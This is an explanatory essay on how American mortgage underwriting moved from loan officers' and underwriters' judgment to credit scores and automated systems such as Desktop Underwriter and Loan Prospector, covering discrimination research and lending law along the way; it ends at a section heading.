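# From Human Judgment to Automated Mortgage Underwriting: How Loan Officers' Role and Responsibility Changed

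## Who decided on a mortgage before automation?

Mortgage underwriting is the work of judging whether a home loan is an acceptable risk. For most of the twentieth century, American lenders relied on trained employees to read each application file, compare it with written guidelines and judge the risk. Even in 1990, the decision was not one person's alone. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored enterprises that buy mortgages from lenders, released computer programs that could assess a file instead, called Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector respectively. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes how predictions from statistical models largely replaced human assessments of credit risk over that decade. This changed the work of lending staff and made it harder to say who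 had decided on a loan and who should be held responsible if the borrower stopped paying.

Before automation, the underwriter decided whether the lender would take the risk, based on the assembled file. The loan officer, also called a loan originator, dealt with the borrower, took the application and usually earned a commission. A loan officer could argue for a customer but generally did not approve the loan.

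### One application in about 1990

Before automation, a loan officer could end a mortgage application but had no power to approve one. Borrowers filled in a standard form, sometimes at the lender's office and sometimes at home with a mortgage broker, an independent intermediary who places applications with lenders but doesn't lend money. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study of race and lending, describes the next step based on many conversations with lenders and underwriters. The loan officer, or whoever took in the form, judged on the spot whether the loan had a chance. If it had none, the lender could deny it immediately. Bank examiners also worried that staff talked people out of applying at all, which left no denial on record.

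If the couple's application went forward, a processor assembled the file. The processor asked the employer to confirm the job and pay, asked the bank to confirm the deposits, and obtained a credit report. The bank's reply also gave some idea of whether the down payment came from savings, a gift, or another loan. An appraiser estimated the value of the house. The processor did not make the credit decision, but the underwriter could base it only on what the processor had put in the file.

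The underwriter then approved the loan, refused it, or approved it with conditions. *The GE Compliance Checker* (Bynum, Noble and colleagues, 1995), a paper on guideline-checking software at GE Capital's mortgage business, gives the example of a self-employed borrower who must first prove two years' income.

Our couple also needed private mortgage insurance, because they wanted to borrow more than 80 percent of the house's value. The borrower buys this policy, which covers part of the lender's loss after a default. Insurers had their own underwriters, and their refusal usually ended the application. Munnell and colleagues' data show that insurers had turned down 75 percent of the white applicants and 82.5 percent of the black and Hispanic applicants who applied for this insurance and were denied a mortgage. Among approved applicants, the figure was about 1 percent. Insurers looked at much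 the same facts as lenders, so lenders would have rejected many of these applications anyway. Still, when a buyer with a small down payment was refused, the person who made that decision may well have worked for the insurer rather than the lender.

Lenders arranged the work in different ways. *What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination In America*, a 1999 study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, describes a two-day visit to a small mortgage company that still used neither automated underwriting nor credit scores. Six "loan counselors" met customers and took applications, four processors collected documents, and one underwriter assessed files for government-insured loans. An outside firm underwrote the conventional loans, meaning those without government insurance. The counselors typed factual comments into the file for the underwriter, and staff discussed every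 pending application at a weekly meeting. Any file that failed more than one guideline went to the company's president, and the company denied nobody until both she and the underwriter had reviewed the case. Counselors and processors earned salaries plus a commission of 0.1 percent of the amount they helped lend.

### Credit, capacity and collateral

Underwriters sorted the evidence into three categories, known in the trade as the three Cs. A history of underwriting from Duke University describes them as the accepted criteria for decades. Credit is the borrower's record of repaying debts, which underwriters read as a sign of willingness to pay. Capacity is the ability to pay out of income and savings. Collateral is the house, which the lender can sell if the borrower defaults.

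Two ratios summarized much of this. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the loan divided by the value of the home, so the couple's is $90,000 / $100,000, or 90 percent. If the appraiser valued the house at only $95,000, their LTV would rise to almost 95 percent with no change in their finances. A high LTV raises the lender's risk because an owner with little equity has less reason to keep paying when prices fall, and the lender recovers less from a sale.

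The debt-to-income ratio (DTI) divides monthly debt payments by gross monthly income, and lenders calculated it twice. Say the couple earns $4,000 a month, would pay $1,080 a month for the house, and pays another $440 a month on a car and credit cards.

- Housing costs alone: $1,080 / $4,000 = 27 percent.
- All debts: ($1,080 + $440) / $4,000 = 38 percent.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set guideline maximums of 28 percent of income for housing costs and 36 percent for all debts. The couple's housing costs are within the guideline, but their total debt payments exceed it by $80 a month.

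The decision on such a file depended on how strictly the lender applied the limit. Foote and colleagues say that before 1990 lending staff applied "knockout rules", maximum cutoffs on single measures such as LTV or DTI. Under a pure knockout rule, a loan that exceeds any one limit is rejected, however strong the rest of the file. Duke University describes the two enterprises' purchase criteria in those terms.

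Lenders applied the debt ratios less strictly than that description suggests. Bynum and colleagues distinguish the points that a guideline fixed rigidly, such as the LTV limit, the type of dwelling and whether the owner would live there, from the larger number that it left flexible. Fannie Mae's own guide allowed a lender to exceed the 28 percent benchmark for housing costs if it documented the "compensating factors" that justified doing so. More than half the applications in Munnell and colleagues' sample exceeded one of the two debt benchmarks, and lenders approved and sold some loans with ratios above 36 percent for housing and 44 percent for all debts. An excess like the couple's $80 therefore often required only an explanation from the underwriter.

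### Rules from the secondary market

A lender in Boston cared about Fannie Mae's view of a debt ratio because of the secondary market, where lenders sell their loans to get cash to lend again. This market was not always so influential. According to Duke University, local savings and loan associations did much of the lending through roughly the middle of the twentieth century, and they relied on local knowledge of their borrowers. Congress had set up Fannie Mae in 1938, but before 1970 it mostly bought loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. In 1970 Congress created Freddie Mac and allowed both enterprises to buy conventional loans. Freddie Mac began packaging such loans into securities for investors the next year. As that business grew in the 1980s, almost all major lenders came to accept the two enterprises' standards.

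Neither enterprise had to order lenders to follow its guidelines. A lender could move a borrower who fell outside them to another loan program, keep the loan on its own books or turn the borrower away. Bynum and colleagues explain that an underwriter who reads a guideline too strictly loses the lender a loan that the investor would have bought, while one who reads it too loosely leaves the lender with a loan it cannot sell. A buyer could also return a bad loan after the sale.

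The rules were extensive. Investors often revised them every quarter, and lenders had their own variations. GE underwrote loans for other lenders on contract, and its software eventually held more than 170 guidelines for 70 lenders. Before the software, GE's underwriters checked each file by looking through a shelf of binders, which took between thirty minutes and an hour.

### Judgment in the marginal file

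An application required little judgment if the borrower had a clean credit record, ample cash and ratios inside the limits, and was buying a single-family house in a desirable neighborhood. Munnell and colleagues remarked in 1992 that a computer could probably approve such an application. But fewer than 20 percent of borrowers had no blemishes. For the rest, the underwriter had to decide whether a strength made up for a weakness. A large down payment or a record of carrying high housing costs might offset a high debt ratio, and a letter from a creditor or proof that an old misfortune had passed might offset late payments.

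People in the trade did not think they could write this skill down. Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner had to try because they were building software for Countrywide, a large mortgage lender. Their 1995 paper, *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System*, calls underwriting "an art that is taught from one generation of underwriters to the next", in a passage that Foote and colleagues quote at length. Underwriters took years to learn it, and they used intuition rather than a fixed sequence of steps to judge how the strong and weak parts of a file affected one another.

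In *Discriminating Risk*, Stuart (2003) used interviews and a close reading of the industry's standard procedures to study how lending staff interpret files. He dates the first formal risk criteria to the 1920s and 1930s, so an underwriter in 1990 was applying personal judgment with concepts the industry had been refining for about sixty years.

Managers complained that decisions depended on who read the file. In *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System*, Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe say that mortgage insurance underwriting at GE relied heavily on individual experience, and that underwriters were under constant pressure to spend less time on each application. GE wanted an underwriter in Boston to reach the same decision on a Texas loan as an underwriter in Texas would. Countrywide's developers also listed consistency among their aims. Both papers come from people who were developing systems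 to fix the problem, so they are better evidence of what managers believed than of how often underwriters disagreed.

### Race and discretion in Boston

The complaint about race has much more data behind it, and racial discrimination was once part of the written rules. In the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration told appraisers in its underwriting manual to give lower values to homes in minority communities, a form of what became known as redlining. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed the practice. By 1990 attention had shifted to how lenders used their discretion.

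In 1990, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act first required lenders to report every applicant's race and income and the outcome of the application. Nationally, black and Hispanic applicants were two to three times as likely as white applicants to be denied. Lenders answered that the reports left out credit histories, debts and loan-to-value ratios. To fill this gap, Munnell and colleagues asked the 131 Boston-area lenders with at least 25 applications each for 38 more facts about every black and Hispanic applicant for a conventional loan and about a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. After dropping refinancings, withdrawals and incomplete records, they had 3,062 applications. Lenders had denied 10.3 percent of the white applicants and 28.1 percent of the black and Hispanic applicants.

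| | White, approved | White, denied | Black or Hispanic, approved | Black or Hispanic, denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing costs / income (median) | 26.0% | 26.6% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| All debts / income (median) | 33.0% | 37.0% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| Loan-to-value ratio (median) | 77.3% | 83.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Share with poor credit history | 14.6% | 38.9% | 23.4% | 51.5% |

The lenders were right that Black and Hispanic applicants had weaker credit records and smaller down payments, as the table shows. To see whether these differences explained the gap in denials, Munnell and colleagues estimated a logit regression, an equation that gives the probability of denial from all the recorded facts at once, and then added race. The financial facts explained much of the gap, but a sizeable part remained. In the 1992 version, minority applicants with the same characteristics as the white applicants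 would have been denied 17 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the white applicants.

The 1996 journal version has different figures. According to the Boston Fed (2020), the gap in denial rates fell from 18 percentage points to just over 8 once the researchers accounted for the added facts. Applicants with the minority group's characteristics would have been denied 28 percent of the time if they were black or Hispanic and 20 percent if they were white. Part of the difference between the two versions' figures comes from whose characteristics the researchers held fixed.

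The remainder came from imperfect files. Lenders approved minority applicants with unblemished credentials about 97 percent of the time. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders were more willing to overlook a flaw when the applicant was white. An examiner reading one file at a time would rarely catch this, since nearly every denied file contained some flaw that could justify the denial.

Critics attacked the study for years. Browne and Tootell (1995), who co-wrote it, sorted the objections into five groups: default rates, missing variables, the form of the equation, its fit, and errors in the data. The most persistent objection came from Peter Brimelow and Leslie Spencer. They argued that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, those who were approved should have defaulted less often than white borrowers, yet foreclosure rates in white and minority neighborhoods looked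 similar.

The inference fails because it compares averages. Suppose lenders accept white applicants with up to a 5 percent chance of default, and half of those approved carry a 1 percent risk and half a 5 percent risk, for an average of 3 percent. Suppose they accept minority applicants only up to 4 percent, and half of those approved carry a 3 percent risk and half a 4 percent risk, for an average of 3.5 percent. The minority borrowers default more often even though lenders held them to a stricter standard. Browne and Tootell made this argument with a similar hypothetical table. They added that the foreclosure figures covered neighborhoods, not individual borrowers, and did not record the owners' race.

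HUD's researchers re-ran the Boston data for a 1999 study and reached a more cautious conclusion than either camp. They found that no reasonable correction for data errors, missing variables or negotiated loan terms removed the large effect of minority status. But this result proved that lenders treated similar applicants differently only if all lenders used the same underwriting guidelines, and nobody knew whether they did. If guidelines varied, some of the gap could reflect standards that disadvantaged minority applicants, with or without a business reason. The researchers looked for signs of this and found almost the same effect at lenders that specialized in minority borrowers as at the rest. They concluded that the Boston study established a strong presumption of discrimination that lenders would have to rebut, which seems the fairest reading of the 1990 evidence.

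Using much later data, by contrast, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that observable risk explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. However, those applications had gone through automated underwriting, so they cannot establish what underwriters did in Boston in 1990.

The small company that HUD's researchers visited suggests how a racial gap in denials might arise without anyone intending it. The researchers were impressed by its layers of review and by its staff's belief that the process was color-blind. But the company denied 28 percent of black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants, while lenders across the metropolitan area denied 39 and 25 percent. Its gap was only a little wider than the area's, at 18 percentage points against 14, but for government-insured loans, after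 adjustment for income, it denied black and Hispanic applicants more often than the area average and white applicants less often. One possible explanation, which the researchers could not confirm, was that loan counselors, who worked hard to help customers repair weak applications, found it easier to work with white customers. If they were right, an underwriter who never saw the applicant's race could still have passed on an inequality that began with the staff who put the file together.

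### Too few defaults to learn from

On the whole, lenders did not know which applicants were likely to default, although the argument over default rates assumed they did. Foote and colleagues point out that mortgage defaults are rare, so a single underwriter was unlikely to see enough of them to learn, for example, how much a large down payment should offset a high debt ratio. If an underwriter approved 500 loans a year and one in a hundred ended in foreclosure, only five of each year's loans would fail, and they would fail over later years, when another company might own the loans or collect the payments. Experience taught underwriters what colleagues and investors would accept, not which borrowers would repay. When Freddie Mac later compared underwriters' judgments with how the loans turned out, the judgments had almost no predictive value.

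Lenders as institutions knew little more. Munnell and colleagues had to model what lenders considered rather than what they should have considered, because little was known about which applicants later defaulted. Few people had studied this because home loans had seemed so safe. According to Browne and Tootell, as late as 1995 most lenders had not been tracking the causes of default, and neither had the secondary market whose guidelines they followed.

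## How did consumer lending move from judgment to scores?

In the late 1950s, finance companies, which made small personal loans, began using statistics on past defaults to choose borrowers, more than thirty years before most mortgage lenders did. They used scorecards, formulas that give points for facts about an applicant and compare the total with a cutoff. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) traces their development at Fair, Isaac & Company, the California firm behind the FICO credit score, largely through interviews with people who worked there.

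Spiegel, a mail-order company in Chicago, reportedly scored applicants by hand in the 1950s, before Fair, Isaac did. William Fair and Earl Isaac turned scoring into a product. They founded their firm in 1956 and later wrote to fifty of the country's top consumer lenders to explain the idea. Only American Investment, a finance company based in St. Louis, replied. By 1958 it had two scorecards, one for customers in the St. Louis area and one for the rest of the state. By 1960 Fair, Isaac had developed a system for all 800 of American Investment's offices.

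### Building a scorecard

Fair, Isaac's analysts worked from a lender's old loans, recording what the lender had known when each customer applied and how the loan stood at a later date. Before comparing the two, they had to decide what counted as a bad loan. One lender might count a single missed payment, while another might count only three months without any payment. The choice of later date also mattered, because a loan that looked good after one year could still fail in the second.

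Until the mid-1970s, turning loan records into data was mostly manual work. Analysts photographed handwritten ledger cards in suburban loan offices, and women working from home converted them to numerical codes for a few cents a file. Former coders told Poon that every company kept its payment logs differently, so they had to interpret the entries rather than just copy them. Some of the judgment involved in lending had therefore moved to coders who never met the borrowers.

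The analysts then worked out how many points each fact deserved. Here is a simplified example with invented figures. A lender's sample holds 1,000 loans, of which 900 turned out good and 100 bad, so the overall odds of a good loan are 9 to 1. Homeowners account for 540 of the good loans and 30 of the bad ones, which gives them odds of 18 to 1. Renters account for the other 360 good loans and 70 bad ones, so their odds are about 5 to 1. If 20 points stand for a doubling of the odds, the points for each group are:

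points = 20 × log₂(group's odds / overall odds)

Homeowners get 20 points and renters get −16. Suppose the same calculation gives 20 points for five or more years in the same job and −8 for less.

| Applicant | Points | Odds of a good loan | Expected share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, five or more years in job | 40 | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| Owner, under five years | 12 | 13.5 to 1 | 6.9% |
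| Renter, five or more years | 4 | about 10 to 1 | 8.9% |
| Renter, under five years | −24 | about 4 to 1 | 20.6% |

Adding points has the same effect as multiplying odds, because the points are logarithms. The first users were clerks in small-town offices who had no statistical training or calculators, so addition was all they could manage. The example also assumes that the two facts are unrelated. But homeowners tend to have held their jobs longer, so a real scorecard has to reduce the points to avoid counting the same strength twice.

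With a cutoff of zero, the lender would accept everyone except the renter with the short job history. Under a knockout rule that required home ownership, the lender would refuse both renters. The scorecard lets a long job history make up for renting and quantifies how much. Mortgage underwriters were still judging this by intuition in 1990.

Managers, not the formula, chose the cutoff. They could use the same card either to keep lending as much as before with fewer defaults or to lend more at the old default rate. Lenders could use it to predict that about 69 of every 1,000 owners with short job histories would turn out bad, but not which ones. According to *what lenders see*, Data & Society's note on Poon's research, operations researchers with military training invented scoring to automate a process, which is different from predicting what a private individual will do.

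The old files covered only people whom the lender had already accepted, so they did not show how rejected applicants would have paid. Fair, Isaac considered each card valid only for the lender and type of loan it came from. The same applicant could be a good risk on one company's card and a poor risk on another's. A custom card cost roughly $32,000 to develop.

### From one lender's card to the FICO score

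Credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders and sell reports on individuals, made a general score possible. Fair, Isaac at first threatened their business by telling lenders that a good scorecard would often let them decide without buying a report, which cost two or three dollars. Around 1980 the company changed course and introduced PreScore, a scorecard that used only bureau data.

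Banks used PreScore to decide who should get credit card offers in the mail. Until then they had given the credit bureaus lists of absolute requirements and dropped anyone who failed one. A Fair, Isaac analyst complained in a 1986 newsletter that such lists also threw out many good prospects. PreScore ranked people instead, so a bank could move its cutoff up or down. The first versions were still custom-built for each bank, but Fair, Isaac then built generic ones from samples of each bureau's data and installed them on the bureaus' own computers, so lenders with no useful loan history could buy scores too.

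Foote and colleagues date the first modern FICO score to 1989. Poon reports that Fair, Isaac had agreements with all three national credit bureaus by 1991. Some of the pressure came from large card lenders, who threatened to leave one bureau, TRW, when it tried to back out. The bureaus' data differed, so their formulas did too, but Fair, Isaac scaled the results so that a given number meant the same level of risk at each.

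Poon argues that this common scale changed how people understood credit risk. Under the old custom cards, risk was an estimate based on one lender's experience. Once lenders everywhere used the same kind of number, it looked like a fact about the borrower. The number also suited a business in which lenders sold their loans, because lenders, insurers and distant investors could all interpret it the same way. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) extends the argument to subprime mortgage finance.

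### Two methods in law

US law distinguishes between scoring and judgment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B to implement the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over the regulation in 2011.

The regulation, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes it, defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically", from key facts about them and the transaction. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must pass four tests:

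- Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable recent period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate applicants in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing losses.
- Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions weaken.

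Everything else is a "judgmental system". The distinction therefore depends on statistical evidence, not on whether a person or a machine applies the system. A table of points that a manager made up from experience would be judgmental in law even if a clerk applied it mechanically. The same seems true of software that only copied underwriters' rules, as the early programs at Countrywide and GE did.

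The category affects how a lender may use an applicant's age. A qualifying scoring system can give points for age, as long as applicants aged 62 or older get at least as many as the most favored younger group. A lender using judgment may consider age only to assess another factor in the particular case, such as whether a borrower close to retirement will have enough income to repay.

The reasons a lender must give for a refusal also depend on whether it used a score or judgment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's current commentary requires a lender that relied on a score to name factors "actually scored in the system", even if the applicant can't see why they matter. In a judgmental system, the reasons must be ones "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", which, unlike the rule for scores, presupposes that a person decided. If a lender uses both methods, it must take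 the reasons from whichever stage the applicant failed.

A lender remains responsible for a credit score even when someone else built the scoring system. Regulation B allows lenders to use such systems, including those built from several lenders' data, and the Federal Reserve Board adopted a comment on this point in June 1995. But the lender must check the system against its own loans once it has enough of them, and if the system fails, it no longer qualifies for that lender. The regulation's definition of a creditor can also include a prospective buyer of the loan who influences the lending decision by indicating whether it will buy.

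According to the commentary, scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, but unequal treatment could still occur where a lender combines a score with individual discretion. The commentary also used to warn that neutral factors in a score could be challenged for their effects on a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, removed that warning and the rest of Regulation B's support for such claims. The rule took effect in July. In it, the Bureau acknowledges that the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under a different law, the Fair Housing Act.

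### British managers lose the authority to lend

The effect of scoring on the people who used to make lending decisions is easiest to see in British banks, where local managers had approved loans themselves. For *'The computer says no'*, Vik (2017) interviewed 32 retired bank staff, mostly former branch managers at Midland (later HSBC) and Barclays, about the years from 1960 to 2010. Most had answered notices in the banks' retirement magazines, so they are not a representative sample, and some were recalling events from decades earlier.

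A traditional manager had a personal lending limit, which reflected how much the bank trusted them. One of Vik's interviewees could lend £100,000 without asking anyone. Losing this authority was a disgrace. One manager recalled that Midland's daily circular of appointments reported it as a transfer "to duties where his signature is no longer required".

Managers lost authority over personal loans first. A Barclays manager recalled that scoring for these loans began in about 1982. At first the scores were advisory and managers could overrule them, but this became harder over time. The same manager got into trouble for refusing customers who had passed scoring. He knew their histories and thought they could not afford the debt, but the bank told him this was not relevant.

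Most of the managers did not mind losing personal loans to a score, and some admitted that it predicted better than they had. Business lending mattered more to them because their status and promotion depended on it. One manager recalled that Midland moved most lending from branches to area offices between 1980 and 1983, leaving the branch manager with only very small personal loans. Scoring of small business loans came later. The change was uneven, and research that Vik cites found that Scottish managers had a great deal of autonomy over business loans in the early 1990s. *IT-enabled credit risk modernization*, a case study from 1993 to 1996, describes how a major British bank introduced a computer decision-support system for lending to mid-sized companies.

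Banks moved lending decisions from local managers to area offices, processing centers and scoring systems, and replaced many of the managers with clerks. The managers who stayed had sales targets, which banks tied to pay in the 1990s. One manager's area director called him almost every day to ask what he was selling. In *Lists come alive*, Leyshon and Thrift (1999) describe the wider change as a downgrading of the knowledge of local managers and their staff, in favor of data that let a bank sort good customers from bad at a distance.

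Banks were also cutting costs, closing branches and centralizing their administration, so a manager could lose lending authority to an area office even without scoring. Scoring, however, also protected managers from blame when loans defaulted, which even those who resented losing their discretion could welcome. A former Midland manager said that if a scored loan went into default, the branch was "protected because it was credit scored" and had passed at the time. A Bank of Scotland subsidiary that introduced scoring in the 1980s made this transfer of responsibility a major selling point to its staff.

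### Why mortgage lenders held back

Credit scoring became common in American mortgage lending only in the ten years before 2003, after decades of use in other consumer credit, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring and Model Development and Maintenance* (2003). Many lenders doubted that a score designed for credit cards could predict mortgage defaults. Unlike credit card debt, a mortgage is secured by a house, which a borrower in trouble can usually sell to repay the loan if it is worth more than the debt.

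Academic theory pointed the same way. According to Foote and colleagues, economists in the 1980s and 1990s were building what is now called the frictionless option model, which treats default as a financial choice. Suppose a couple borrows $90,000 to buy a $100,000 house. If its price falls to $80,000 while they still owe $88,000, they owe 10 percent more than the house is worth. In the model, they stop paying once this gap reaches a threshold, which most versions put between 10 and 25 percent. Losing a job makes no difference, because the model assumes that they can get cheap unsecured loans until things improve. Their credit record is also irrelevant, because the threshold depends on equity, house prices and interest rates.

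The assumption about borrowing is weak because people who have just lost their income usually can't get a cheap unsecured loan. The model also fails to predict that many borrowers who owe far more than the threshold keep paying. Later work put more weight on a "double trigger", in which the borrower suffers a shock such as illness or unemployment and also owes more than the house would sell for. On this view, a credit score should help predict default, because a high score may indicate a steady job or enough savings to cover a few bad months. The down payment also matters, because it makes the borrower less likely to owe more than the house would sell for.

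The debt-to-income ratio (DTI) predicts default much less well than underwriters had assumed. A borrower who loses their only income can't afford the debt payments, whether those payments had taken 28 or 40 percent of it. A 1996 Federal Reserve study quoted by Foote and colleagues found the initial ratio "at best, only weakly related" to default once other factors were taken into account.

Freddie Mac began extensive research on loan performance in the early 1990s and found that credit scores predicted foreclosure. Borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to go through foreclosure as those with scores above 660. Foreclosures were rare, however. If 0.2 percent of the higher-scoring group lost their homes, for example, a rate 18 times as high would be 3.6 percent, and more than 96 percent of the lower-scoring group would still avoid foreclosure.

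### Freddie Mac's letter of July 1995

In July 1995, Michael Stamper, Freddie Mac's executive vice president for risk management, wrote to the companies that sold it loans and encouraged them to use credit scores. The letter, which Foote and colleagues quote, set three levels of review.

| FICO score | What the underwriter should do |
|---|---|
| Over 660 | Carry out a "basic" review |
| 620 to 660 | Carry out a more "comprehensive" review |
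| Below 620 | Be "cautious" and examine every aspect of the credit history in detail |

The score determined how closely underwriters examined an application, but they still decided whether to approve it. They had little discretion when the score was below 620, because the letter required them to treat it as a strong indicator that the borrower was not sufficiently willing to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. Freddie Mac had found a higher foreclosure rate among these borrowers as a group, and the letter turned that finding into a presumption about each borrower's character.

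A score of 720 or more gave the underwriter more freedom. If the underwriter confirmed that the borrower's credit reputation was excellent, the score could offset a DTI somewhat above the usual guideline. For example, after the letter, an underwriter could use a score of 730 as the compensating factor needed to approve a couple whose debt payments took 38 percent of their income, just over the guideline. If the couple's score were 640, the underwriter would review the application more closely and need to find some other strength.

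Fannie Mae recommended the same cutoffs within a few months. To follow the advice, a lender needed only a credit bureau score and an underwriter to read the file, not automated underwriting software. Ann Schnare, a Freddie Mac executive, said in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* that her company had been the first major player to promote scores "as an aid to manual underwriting". Freddie Mac also issued a one-page worksheet that let underwriters add up the risks of a whole application by hand.

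The new advice changed how underwriters divided their attention. In the late-1990s American Banker article *Fair, Isaac Sees Wider Use of Credit Scoring*, Roger Smith of Compass Bank in Alabama said underwriters did not have to look as closely at a file with a passing score. He meant this as praise, since loans went through faster and with less paperwork. But it also meant an underwriter could approve a loan after relying on the score for much of the credit review.

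## How did the first mortgage underwriting systems reach a decision?

The first large automated underwriting systems worked in two ways. Some developers studied how underwriters decided and wrote rules that a computer could apply. Others used records of old loans, rather than underwriters' reasoning, to estimate which new loans would default. In 1995, Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter (DU), which mainly applied the company's existing rules, and Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector (LP), which applied a statistical prediction of default. Both systems gave lenders a short recommendation.

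### Rules copied from underwriters

Countrywide began developing its Loan-Underwriting Expert System, known as CLUES, in 1991 because it could not find enough underwriters. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) quotes the system's developers on a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters" during an earlier refinancing boom, when homeowners rushed to replace their mortgages with cheaper ones. The company wanted each employee to handle more loans and did not set out to change which loans it made.

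An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a set of if-then rules. Countrywide's developers based their rules on decisions they observed expert underwriters make, not on a study of which loans had failed. As an invented example, a rule might allow debt payments of up to 40 percent of income if the borrower had no late payments in the past two years and enough savings for six months of mortgage payments. Rules like this could handle trade-offs that a single cutoff could not, but the leeway in each rule came from what underwriters were used to accepting.

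CLUES took selected facts from the application, the credit report and the appraisal. It then either approved the loan or passed the file to a human underwriter. After an approval, Countrywide funded the loan without requiring another review. Talebzadeh and colleagues report that the company began using CLUES in February 1993. By early 1995 it was processing more than 8,500 loans a month with the system at over 300 branches.

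CLUES could approve a loan application or refer it to an underwriter, but only an underwriter could refuse one. An underwriter could therefore still approve a sound application that CLUES had referred, and the company lost only some time. Approving a weak application was a more serious mistake, because the loan could be paid out without an underwriter reviewing the credit decision.

GE built a narrower program, a compliance checker, to replace its shelf of binders. It tested whether a loan met the rules of the investor who might buy it. By 1995 it held 230 rules and ran in under 30 seconds. Bynum and colleagues describe two classes of message. A "fatal" meant that the loan broke a fixed requirement, while a "warning" meant that it fell outside a flexible guideline. For a warning, the underwriter decided whether something else in the file made up for the problem. The program also suggested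 how to correct each problem. GE later sold the checker together with GENIUS, its program for judging risk in mortgage insurance.

### Fannie Mae's guidelines as software

Fannie Mae tested Desktop Underwriter (DU) with a group of lenders in 1994 and released it in June 1995. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that early versions largely automated Fannie Mae's existing guidelines for human underwriters. A lender that adopted DU in 1995 could therefore expect similar decisions to before, but faster.

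Fannie Mae's main aim for Desktop Underwriter (DU) was to make lending faster. *Desktop Underwriter* (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997), written by the system's developers, describes plans to cut the processing time for a mortgage from eight weeks to five days and the cost of making one by $1,000. The developers also wanted lenders to interpret the guidelines in the same way, and they argued that DU reduced discrimination by taking subjective reasoning out of the decision. Applying one set of rules to every file would stop lenders from overlooking flaws more readily for white applicants, as they had in Boston, but it would not change the effect of a rule that itself put minority applicants at a disadvantage.

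### Predictions from old loans

Freddie Mac began with the loans it had already bought, many of which were old enough to show how they turned out. *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, the 1996 Federal Reserve study by Avery, Bostic and colleagues that found the debt-to-income ratio (DTI) a weak predictor, gives an idea of what such records contain. It cites an analysis of nearly 425,000 mortgages made between 1975 and 1983 and bought by Freddie Mac. The analysis counted the loans that had ended in foreclosure by the end of 1992 and the share of the balance that each foreclosure cost. Multiplying the foreclosure rate by the average share lost gives a rough average loss for every $100 lent.

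| Loan-to-value ratio (LTV) | Loans that defaulted | Share of balance lost per default | Average loss per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–70% | 0.24% | 22.3% | $0.05 |
| 71–80% | 1.11% | 29.2% | $0.32 |
| 81–90% | 2.74% | 34.4% | $0.94 |
| 91–95% | 6.20% | 47.9% | $2.97 |

Loans in the bottom row cost about nine times as much as those in the second row. No single underwriter saw enough failed loans to learn this, but analysts with data on hundreds of thousands of loans could measure the difference and how it varied with borrowers' credit records.

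Avery and colleagues distinguish credit history scores, such as FICO, from application scores, which combine the credit history score with the down payment, debts, savings and other facts about the loan. LP based its recommendations on an application score, so the FICO score was a heavily weighted input but not the only one.

Like Freddie Mac, some mortgage insurers developed systems to score applications. PMI had been working since the 1980s on a statistical system that gave each application a risk score from 1 to 100. MGIC told a trade magazine in 1995 that its automated scoring approved about 30 percent of applications and that its underwriters read the rest.

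Models like these are better at ranking borrowers than at forecasting how many will default. In *Where Business Models Worked, and Didn’t, and Are Most Needed Now*, an article for the credit bureau Experian, Straka (2012) explains that credit scoring typically ranks people by risk without trying to project the actual default rate at each score. The ranking can stay correct even if the number of defaults doubles. An "accept" from such a system therefore depended on where the model ranked the application and where managers at Freddie Mac had set the cutoff.

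Lenders noticed the new standards as soon as they tried Loan Prospector (LP) in a 1994 pilot program. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's 2024 paper, lenders told trade journals that LP was approving borrowers with higher debts than the manual rules allowed. One 1996 report described approvals at debt-to-income ratios as high as 72 percent, twice the usual manual limit. At first, these approvals went to borrowers with something to offset the debt, such as a good credit record, a large down payment or substantial savings.

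In 1996, Peter Mahoney and Peter Zorn illustrated automated underwriting with the example of Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Gainesville, Georgia, who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The mortgage payments would take about $700 a month, nearly 45 percent of her income, and many lenders would have turned her down. With automated underwriting, she was approved in three days. Zorn worked for Freddie Mac and the example was meant to promote the method, so it doesn't show how often such borrowers succeeded.

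### One submission from start to finish

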